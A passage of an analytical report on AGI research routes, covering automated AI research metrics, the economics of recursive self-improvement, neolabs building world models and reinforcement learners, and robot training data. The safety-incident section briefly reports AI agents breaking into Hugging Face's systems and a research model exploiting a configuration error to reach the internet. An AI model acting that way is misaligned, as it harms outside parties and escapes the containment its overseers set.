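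The same post gives reasons for caution. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities. Agents that need this much help may be comparable to a fairly ordinary intern, but they are a long way from finding the successor to language models. OpenAI also relied on an automated classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded.

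Anthropic has tried to measure AI's involvement across all of its research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but no area of the work had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March, which makes the rise slightly faster.

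Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating, so outsiders can't easily check them. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work with no human time, and everything else took as long as before, the same staff would get through only about 35% more work.

Anthropic's essay also reports more direct tests. In one, the company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, agents investigated how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost through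 weak supervision. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Judgment is harder to test, and Anthropic's attempt is the most relevant evidence on missing ideas. The company chose 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had various models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was strong, it rated the models' proposals as better only about 20% of the time. The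 models seem to be good at avoiding ordinary mistakes, which saves a lot of time, but a new paradigm probably depends more on moments like those in the second set.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which Anthropic thought somewhat high. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had criticised similar evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much research might speed up before full automation.

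There is little independent testing. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton-based project that gives agents long, messy tasks and studies the logs. In its first study, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into the App Store for about $1,000, of which development cost $25. In the second, agents took on research questions from unpublished conference papers. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases don't prove much, but they fit the pattern in the companies' own figures, in which agents are much better at carrying out research than at judging it.

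### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even complete automation would not guarantee runaway progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would go on accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. That happens when each improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a proportionally larger one. They write the condition as a product of three numbers:

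return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate uses a return of 1. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

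Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point from a baseline of February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that coding agents helped engineers. Anthropic's best models had gained about 16 points since then. If its researchers had become four times as productive, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

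The gap between 9% and 15% makes this conclusion look more secure than it is. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of training is counted. If research effort still only triples, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then already be sustaining itself if the fourfold figure were right, but that figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point, below both thresholds. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than people's productivity does. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each point is growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

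The paper's distinction between narrow and broad progress matters more for the choice of route. Agents improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. If training has two parts of equal cost and agents can improve only one, then even reducing that part's cost to nothing makes training only twice as efficient. Further progress requires improving the other part. The paper calls this a "growth spurt".

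Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that agents will keep raising benchmark scores but remain weak at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They also say that a system built to raise benchmark scores might make such a breakthrough along the way. A company that treats automated research as its fallback is counting on the second possibility.

Limited compute could also slow the loop. The paper cites evidence that better algorithms have helped mainly in large training runs. If that continues, automated researchers will need ever larger and more expensive runs to get the full benefit of their own ideas.

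### The money, and what the pauses did

The sums are already very large. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. By August 2026, according to OpenAI, its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, or roughly $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

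Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. They estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, and faster at some, but outside investors still fund most of the companies' spending.

Coding agents are part of the reason this money stays with language models. Customers buy them, and they also speed up the company's own research, so the same spending improves both a product and a research tool. Robots and world models would have to improve a great deal before they sold as well or helped research as much.

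In 2026 a series of safety incidents interrupted work on the main route, which provided a rough test of whether an interruption would push a company towards another route. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the allocation of processors to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

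Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI shifted the chips to its other models, and there is no sign that any went to another route. A cap on all large training runs might still redirect research, as in the earlier example of the two laboratories, but restricting a single model mostly frees up chips for the next most capable one.

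OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's, both urged the industry to slow down in September but disagreed about how. If the industry did slow down, it would still be following the same route. OpenAI had repeated its March 2028 target after the first pause.

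### What else each company could use

None of these companies has publicly committed to a fallback. We used each company's public projects to infer which fallback it could reach soonest, but a well-publicised project may have a small budget.

Google has the widest choice of hedges. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, made its name with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. In 2025 it presented Genie 3, a world model that generates scenes a user can move around in, and SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games and improves through practice. It has already run SIMA 2 in worlds that Genie 3 generated. DeepMind also built Gemini Robotics, which controls robots, and Google's researchers have published work on continual learning. Google could probably switch to learning from simulated experience sooner than any rival because it has the agent, the worlds and its own chips. But SIMA 2 and Gemini Robotics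 are weaker hedges than they look, because both build on Gemini, Google's language model, and might stall if it did.

OpenAI has been less consistent. In 2019 it trained a team of agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. It closed its robotics team by 2021 and later began hiring roboticists again. In 2024 it presented its video generator, Sora, as a step towards simulating the world. Its nearest fallback is probably continual learning, because it has years of experience with reinforcement learning and its agents already produce long records of what they tried and what happened. Continual learning would also be the smallest departure from the main route, so it would help least if the problem lay in language models themselves.

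Anthropic has the fewest visible alternatives. In a 2025 experiment called Project Fetch, its staff used Claude to help program a robot dog, but that tested how useful a language model is to people working with robots. Anthropic expects robotics to follow quickly once AI can improve itself, so it treats robots as a result of success rather than another route to general AI. Continual learning is probably its nearest fallback too, for much the same reasons as at OpenAI. If its automated researchers couldn't find a new paradigm, it would probably have to hire people who had one or buy a neolab.

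Meta also bets mainly on language models, but has done more work on AI for the physical world than OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025 it released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learnt from video and could plan simple robot movements. Yann LeCun, the leading advocate of that approach, left Meta at the end of the year. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a newer Meta project called Tactus, a glove that records touch and hand position while a person handles objects. Cameras often miss these details because something blocks the view. Robots could learn to handle objects from such recordings. A world model for robots is probably the fallback Meta could reach soonest, if enough of LeCun's former colleagues have stayed.

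xAI's best hedge belongs to another company. Elon Musk runs both xAI, which makes the Grok language models, and Tesla, which has a large fleet of cars with cameras and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Together they could probably start on embodied learning at scale sooner than the others, because Tesla can manufacture the bodies. They would still have to collect the experience. Driving data teaches a machine a lot about roads and very little about picking things up, and Tesla has shareholders of its own who may not want to pay for xAI's fallback.

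## New laboratories that bet on world models or on learning from experience

Several well-known researchers who doubt that language models will reach AGI have left the large companies and started their own laboratories. Yann LeCun, who used to run Meta's AI research, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris to build world models. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn from their own experience. A third company, Flapping Airplanes, is betting on models that learn from much less data. The founders disagree about what language models lack.

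### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun agrees that LLMs are useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but he doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. At a Paris conference in July, he argued that a four-year-old has learnt more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

The size of the child's lead in data depends on the assumptions. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day and the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the brain receives about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes by the fourth birthday. At four bytes per token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens receives 4 × 10¹³ bytes, about a third as much, and one trained on 30 trillion receives nearly the same amount as the child. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. Each moment of vision is almost identical to the one before,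 and LeCun's own method deliberately discards most of the picture. Blind children receive far less sensory data and still grow up understanding the world.

His argument about prediction is better. A language model can describe what should happen when a gripper touches a cup, but *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) points out that this is different from reliably predicting what will happen. A robot needs to make reliable predictions, and so does anything else that has to choose between actions it can't undo.

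Many researchers disagree with LeCun. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* mentions his debate with DeepMind's Adam Brown, and notes that some people at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect LLMs to go a long way. They can point out that current models also train on images and video, and that coding agents act and see the results thousands of times a day, though only in software. They can also point to the definition of AGI, which only requires a system to match people at most cognitive tasks. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, correctly observes in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, but a system could meet that definition without hands. LeCun's objection matters for AGI only if poor physical prediction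 also limits reasoning about other things, and nobody has shown whether it does.

### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022, and AMI Labs is building on it. It has two main parts. An encoder, E, turns an observation such as a camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor, P, takes that embedding and an action and guesses the embedding of the next observation. If x is the current image, a the action and x′ the next image, training tries to make this loss small:

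loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. R is a penalty that rules out a degenerate solution, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

A language model instead gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This works because the list of tokens is fixed. Images have no such list, so a model that predicts pixels has to produce the whole next image, including every leaf and reflection. The usual reason for preferring a JEPA, given in *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), is that it doesn't have to use capacity on changing light and shifting backgrounds.

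The saving creates a problem that the other two methods don't have. Their targets are words or pixels, which come from the data, so the model can't alter them. In a JEPA the encoder produces both the input and the target, so it can make prediction easy by ignoring the image. If E returns (0, 0) for every image, P only has to output (0, 0) to make the first term of the loss zero. Researchers call this collapse. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving cars, defines it as all representations converging to one constant vector and becoming useless.

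Researchers have three common remedies, which *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) lists:

- A second encoder, usually a slowly updated copy of the first, supplies the targets, and the training procedure doesn't let the prediction error change it directly. The main encoder then can't move the target to meet its guess.
- A penalty on variance and covariance forces each number in the embedding to vary from image to image, and stops different numbers from carrying the same information.
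- A penalty pushes the embeddings as a whole towards a bell-shaped distribution, which a single constant obviously doesn't match.

Once trained, the model can plan. A robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf, and encodes it. The planner then proposes sequences of actions, uses P to predict the final embedding for each, and ranks the sequences by how close that embedding is to the goal's. Ten possible moves at each of five steps give 100,000 sequences, so planners usually sample some, keep the best, and sample again near those. The robot can then carry out the first action, look again and replan.

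### What the experiments found

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is the best-known large-scale test of a world model. Meta first trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model on over a million hours of video and a million images, with no data about actions. It then trained a version that takes actions into account on about 62 hours of robot data. The researchers used this version to control robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. It completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, according to *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo*.

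This supports LeCun's claim that a machine can learn a lot about physical events by watching. The model was trained on about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot data. But the tasks were short and took place in controlled laboratories. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, a job that needed five such steps in a row, with no chance to recover, would succeed 33% of the time.

V-JEPA 2 plans faster than models that generate pixels, but it is still slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes for a pixel-generating planner, a 15-fold difference. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* gives a larger figure, up to 30 times faster than Nvidia's Cosmos. At 16 seconds per action, a job of 20 actions takes over five minutes of planning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) shows that much smaller models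 can reduce planning time. Its JEPA has only 15 million parameters and learns directly from pixels. On a range of two- and three-dimensional control tasks, it was competitive with world models built on large pretrained networks and planned up to 48 times faster.

Later in 2026 several groups found that a model can avoid collapse and still have embeddings that are bad for planning. Suppose that moving a cup by ten centimetres changes its embedding by 10 units and tipping it over changes it by 0.1. The planner will then rate a tipped cup in exactly the right place as closer to the goal than an upright one a centimetre away. The embedding contains the information about tipping, but this hardly affects the distance that the planner minimises.

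*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports almost exactly this. Its cup experiments compared three ways of preventing collapse, including LeWorldModel's, and all three mixed tipped cups with upright ones in the embedding space. The paper proposes a different loss, in which the encoder has to help distinguish the true future from other candidates. A constant encoder gives each of 100 candidates a probability of 1%, so its loss is 4.6 under the usual logarithmic loss, compared with zero for a perfect encoder. Collapse therefore no longer produces a low loss, and no extra penalty is needed to prevent it.

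In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026) added a term to LeWorldModel's loss that makes distances between embeddings correlate with distances in the true state of the task, such as the positions of objects. Success rates rose on manipulation and navigation tasks, with several planners. The method needs the true state only during training, but somebody has to supply it and decide which parts matter. That is easy for a cup in a simulator, but it would be much harder for a system meant to learn about the whole world from video, which is the use that makes JEPAs attractive.

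*AVL-JEPA* (2026) describes a related loss of information. The usual remedies keep the embeddings varied overall, but the encoder can still drop the details that determine an action's effects, because a detail that varies little can matter more than one that varies a lot.

Uncertainty is also a problem for a JEPA that makes a single guess. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the guess with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, a ball that goes straight on. Critics of pixel prediction often blame this averaging for blurred pictures, but a single-guess JEPA also averages in its embedding space, where nobody can see the blur. A variational JEPA, which predicts a range of futures, might solve the problem. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, researchers have so far checked that idea only in theory and in toy experiments.

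Researchers are also still working out how JEPAs can plan over long periods. In October 2026 Wancong Zhang, LeCun and three colleagues proposed H-JEPA, a stack of JEPAs in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its predictions become sub-goals for the next level down. This is a sensible way to avoid searching through thousands of tiny movements. But JEPA researchers are still working on plans for simple simulated or laboratory tasks, while language-model agents already work through software tasks that take people hours. JEPAs have shown no comparable ability in mathematics, programming or conversation. This doesn't rule out their reaching AGI, but there is little evidence that they can.

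### World models that generate pictures

On a podcast that AP quotes, LeCun said that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, who founded the neolab World Labs, describes world models more broadly as learning the statistical structure of space and time. Her company's first product, Marble, builds a lasting 3D scene from a few images. A system can do that without predicting the effects of anyone's actions, so Marble doesn't clearly meet this report's narrower definition.

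Google DeepMind's Genie 3 responds to actions. Nvidia, which profits when people train robots on its chips, offers a family of open world models called Cosmos. These generative models have a big practical advantage over a JEPA because their predictions are images. A person can watch a prediction and see that it is wrong, and any agent that works from camera images can practise inside it, as DeepMind's SIMA 2 has done in Genie's worlds. A JEPA's prediction is a list of numbers that software can't use unless it has been trained to read it.

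Pascale Fung, who leads research and innovation at AMI, argued at a conference in July 2026 that JEPAs have a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. AMI has a commercial interest in that claim, but the figures above support it on planning speed. Generative world models seem to have the advantage for training other agents and for letting people check the results.

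The two designs can also be combined. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a model from a university in Abu Dhabi that predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, and then turns the result into video. Having to reconstruct the picture also discourages collapse, because the model can't reconstruct different scenes from the same constant. However, it also means the model has to represent details like the leaves and reflections again.

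Other companies are collecting actions along with pictures, because ordinary video rarely records which action caused what. General Intuition uses clips from Medal, a site where players upload recordings of video games. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* describes the company's model MIRA, which learnt from 10,000 hours of Rocket League, a game of football played with cars. MIRA simulates a four-player match in real time at 20 frames a second and responds to the players' key presses. Games are a cheap source of this kind of data, but a model that has learnt Rocket League's physics may have to unlearn some of it before it can drive a real car.

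### Learning without human data

Silver objects to language models for a different reason. He thinks that systems built on human knowledge can't get far beyond it. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel, which gave the field a remarkable shortcut but will run out, and says that a system that learns for itself has a renewable source. In a 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience", Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted that experience would eventually supply far more training data than people ever have.

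A reinforcement learner tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step and γ is a number slightly below 1. AlphaZero learnt by playing against itself, without needing any human games. It received a reward only at the end of each game, for instance +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A neural network learnt to predict good moves and the likely winner. Search improved on the network's moves, and the network then learnt from the improved moves and the results.

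The best evidence for Silver's view comes from comparing versions of this program. The first AlphaGo began by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learnt only from self-play and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Human examples weren't necessary at Go and may well have held the program back.

It is less clear where the reward would come from outside a game. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, describes reinforcement learning as maximising a reward set by the person training the system, so a system trained "without human data" still depends on human choices. An operator could reward a system running an electricity grid for lower costs and fewer power cuts, and a proof checker can reward a correct proof. There is no similar measure of whether a scientific question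 is good or a law is fair, and asking people to score the answers would bring human judgment back in.

Rewards also have to arrive often enough for an agent to learn from them. Suppose a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. An agent that guesses at random will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it will never learn anything. A language model trained on human text may succeed once in ten attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. This is why the leading laboratories train on human text first. To justify doing without it, Ineffable has to either find another way to get early rewards, such as a series of tasks that get gradually harder, or show that systems that start from human text eventually reach a lower limit.

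Success at games doesn't settle this. A Go program practises in a perfect copy of the world it will work in, with fixed moves and a clear winner. It can play millions of games because losing does no harm. MuZero, a later program, learnt without being told the rules, but it still practised in the game itself. AlphaStar, which reached the top level at the video game StarCraft II, began by copying recordings of human players. StarCraft is far messier than Go but still much simpler than running a business. Three of the six cofounders Ineffable recently named worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so the company presumably knows this problem better than most of its critics.

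FrenchWeb's *Reinforcement learning vs LLM, INEFFABLE INTELLIGENCE lève 937 millions d'euros* lists three unsolved problems: building rich enough environments, paying for the computation that exploration needs, and keeping learning stable at large scale. Simulators would help with the cost, but Sutton is sceptical of them. He has cofounded another company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from an investor that led Ineffable's first round, summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, an agent that learns in simulation and then stops learning will fail in the real world, however well it did in training.

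In continual learning, a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it knew. Sutton says this forgetting is "totally curable" with methods that he and Javed have worked on. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI, regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces and has founded a new lab called Core Automation.

A transfer test would be more informative than another game. Ineffable could train an agent in a thousand simulated environments, put it in a very different one, and compare how many attempts it and an untrained agent need. If the earlier training made little difference, the company would have a useful method for solving problems one at a time, but not general intelligence.

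### Learning more from less data

Flapping Airplanes is betting on data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. If a person has heard or read 200 million words by adulthood, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen roughly 50,000 times as much text. This gap suggests a better learning method exists. Steven Byrnes draws a similar conclusion from the brain.

The genome is too small to hold anything like 10 trillion tokens of experience, which weakens the objection that evolution had already done much of a person's training. A more serious objection is that language models need all that text only once, and can then often learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions. Similarly, V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data, but it had first been trained on a million hours of video. A company that claims to be data-efficient should therefore count all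 the training data, including the data used to train any model it started from.

A data-efficient method could learn from a thousandth of the text and still save no computation, if it used a thousand times as much on each page. It would still be very valuable where data are scarce, as in robotics, rare diseases or the private procedures of one company. It would also remove the worry that good text will run out. Language-model laboratories would probably adopt such a method at once, so if Flapping Airplanes succeeds, it may improve the main route instead of replacing it.

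### The money

*What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, October 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten, had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code. The total is large for companies with so few commercial releases, but it is less than a twentieth of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate.

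| Company | Stated bet | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | "Safe superintelligence", method not stated | $8 billion in total | $32 billion, before Nvidia's latest $5 billion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that people can customise | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| World Labs | 3D world models | $1.23 billion by February 2026 | Sold for about $8 billion in shares |
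| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from experience | $1.1 billion | $5 billion |
| AMI Labs | World models built on JEPA | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the new money |
| General Intuition | World and action models from games | Over $650 million in a year | |

Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, accounts for about a third of the $23 billion if The Economist counted all its funding. The other 28 laboratories would then have raised about $540 million each on average.

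ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026) quotes AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that his company won't have a product in three months or revenue in six. He also joked that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding. AMI has started work in manufacturing and biomedicine, but Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that AMI cofounder Michael Rabbat wouldn't discuss products at a recent conference and said the company would talk about its work when it was ready.

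The chip company AMD has already bought World Labs. World Labs (2026) announced the agreement on 28 September and said that Li would become AMD's chief scientist. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that the deal closed on 13 November. AMD paid entirely in shares, worth about $8.0 billion that day, compared with the $8.2 billion it had announced.

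### Why investors accept long odds

Investors who put $1.1 billion into Ineffable at a $5 billion valuation own about 22% of it, assuming that the valuation includes their money. If success would make the company worth $200 billion, as in the earlier example of the two laboratories, and later fundraising halves their share, their stake would then be worth $22 billion. They would break even with a 5% chance of success if they didn't mind waiting. If they had to wait ten years and required a return of 10% a year, they would need a 13% chance. At 30% a year they would need a 69% chance, and hardly anyone thinks Ineffable's chance is that high.

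An impatient investor must therefore expect to make money some other way, as the first investors in World Labs did. The company raised $230 million in 2024 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*, and two years later AMD bought it for about eight times that valuation. Those investors made several times their money without anything close to AGI. A larger company may still buy a famous research team if its science disappoints, which limits the loss, so the bet depends partly on whether such a buyer exists.

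Investors have also competed hard for a few founders. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* relays a Financial Times report that two Sequoia partners flew to London to meet Silver. The trip shows that they admired his established record, but it gives little evidence about whether reinforcement learning generalises.

Suppliers have further reasons to invest. Nvidia has put money into AMI, Ineffable, World Labs and Safe Superintelligence. It can profit from any route that needs a lot of chips, so its backing is poor evidence that a particular one will work. Google has invested in Ineffable and also rents computing to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors on Google Cloud, so some of what Google and Nvidia invest should come back to them as sales.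 The arrangement gives Google a cheap hedge but makes Ineffable rely on a competitor for its compute.

AMD invested in World Labs before buying it. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (March 2026) said that the hard part of AI was no longer generating tokens and pixels but understanding space. AMD had just bought shares in a spatial-AI company, so it had an obvious interest in saying this. Its commercial motive for the acquisition is easier to believe. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* quotes chief executive Lisa Su as saying that designing chips for the next generation of AI requires a deep understanding of how models are changing. AMD can gain that understanding even if world models never lead to AGI.

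### Are these laboratories a stock of fallbacks?

If language models stalled, the large companies might buy or copy whatever the neolabs had ready. That would support Scott Alexander's expectation of a quick switch and weaken the warning about a Western monoculture. This argument has some merit because the neolabs employ people who would otherwise be improving chatbots and have given them years of funding, although the 29 neolabs provide fewer than 29 fallbacks.

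Many of the new laboratories are still on the language-model route. Thinking Machines sells a service for customising existing models, so a stall in language-model progress would hurt it too. Among the others, AMI, General Intuition and World Labs all rely on some kind of world model, and Silver's agents would use one to predict the consequences of their actions. If learned models of the physical world turn out to be unreliable over long periods, several of these companies will fail together.

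The methods are also at different stages. V-JEPA 2 can move unfamiliar objects around a table, but it would need much more development before it could replace a language model. Ineffable may have the infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning, but a company that switched to its approach would need environments and rewards as well as code. If anyone finds a data-efficient training method, it would be the easiest to adopt, because the existing laboratories could use it with the chips and text they already have.

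A large laboratory that wanted one of these methods might also have trouble getting it. Safe Superintelligence's last reported valuation was $32 billion, so it would be expensive to buy before anyone knew whether its method worked. World Labs now belongs to AMD, though the company has promised to keep supporting widely accessible open models. Google is well placed with Ineffable as an investor and its main supplier of compute, but a minority stake doesn't give it the right to Silver's code. JEPA is the most accessible of these ideas because so much of the research is public. Any large laboratory could start training a JEPA model this week, but it would then have to find people who know how to make it work.

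## Robots and child-like learners

People use the name "embodied AI" for two projects that have little in common. Most robotics companies take a model that has already learnt from text, pictures and video and train it to control a machine. A few researchers want to build something like an infant that learns through a body, with people as its teachers. Their approach makes sense only if having a body matters a great deal to general intelligence, but a robotics company can succeed even if it doesn't matter at all.

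### Giving a trained model a body

The standard design is a vision-language-action model, which begins as a language model that also accepts images. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work, which pair camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", with the movements that followed. The model learns to produce those movements. Some versions predict the movements as tokens, as Emu3 does, while others output a short stretch of continuous motion. The model already recognises cups and sinks, so it mainly needs the robot data to learn how to move.

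A robot that learns by copying demonstrations can make a mistake that puts it in a position no demonstrator was ever in, where it may keep making mistakes. If it makes a mistake on a fraction ε of the steps in a task of T steps, and always recovers at once, it makes about εT mistakes. In the worst case, after its first mistake it errs on every remaining step, for a total of about εT²/2. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is five mistakes instead of 0.1. Developers therefore also record people correcting the robot, or use reinforcement learning so that it learns from its own attempts.

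Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. They suit the robot well because it made the movements itself. However, the RAI Institute, an American robotics laboratory, points out that operators can't easily be quick or dexterous when they must translate each movement into a distant workspace, often without feeling any force. Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025), which presents a model for humanoid robots, describes real humanoid data as costly and time-consuming to acquire.

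Researchers have tried several cheaper substitutes. A person can do the task with a hand-held copy of the robot's gripper, or wear a camera while doing it by hand. Thousands of virtual robots can also practise simultaneously in a simulator, though the RAI Institute warns that simulated physics is often inaccurate for flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts.

On individual tasks, these substitutes can work very well. *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) used a hand-held gripper in a distinctive colour so that software could track its position exactly. In simulation, policies trained only on these human demonstrations reached 88.1% of the performance of policies trained on robot demonstrations. *X-Sim* turns a video of a person into a simulation, rewards a virtual robot for moving the object in the same way, and transfers the result to a real robot.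 On five tasks, it made 30% more progress on average than the comparison methods, and it matched policies that copied robot demonstrations with a tenth of the data collection. *Imitating What Works* (2026) addresses grasps that hold a tool firmly but leave the robot unable to use it. Its method tests each grasp in simulation together with the movement that must follow, and it learnt precise skills from human video without any robot data.

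### Levine's objection to substitutes

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who cofounded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes such as simulations and videos of people can supplement data from real robots but can't replace it. He compares them to a spork, which isn't very good as either a spoon or a fork. A substitute helps only where the behaviour it contains would also work on the robot and the model treats the two situations as alike. A more capable model is better at telling them apart, so it may learn what happens in a simulator without applying any of it to the robot. Developers can hide the differences, for example by editing the human hand out of a video, but this also removes information the model could have used.

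Some readers thought this was obvious, but Levine replied that about half had told him it was obviously right and the other half that it was obviously wrong. One reader objected that tennis players develop most of their skill through drills, so the useful question is how much of the real thing a robot needs. Another noted that a dexterous robot hand is more like a human hand than a gripper, so video of humans should become more useful as robot hands improve.

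The experiments above support these readers, but only for a handful of tasks at a time, and Levine is concerned with general models. Some evidence from general models also counts against his view. Robot models trained on more varied data come to represent human and robot movements in similar ways, although nobody has specified how the two correspond. This suggests that a better model doesn't always separate substitute data from real robot data. But that variety came largely from real robots, so Levine's practical advice to collect a lot of robot data still seems right.

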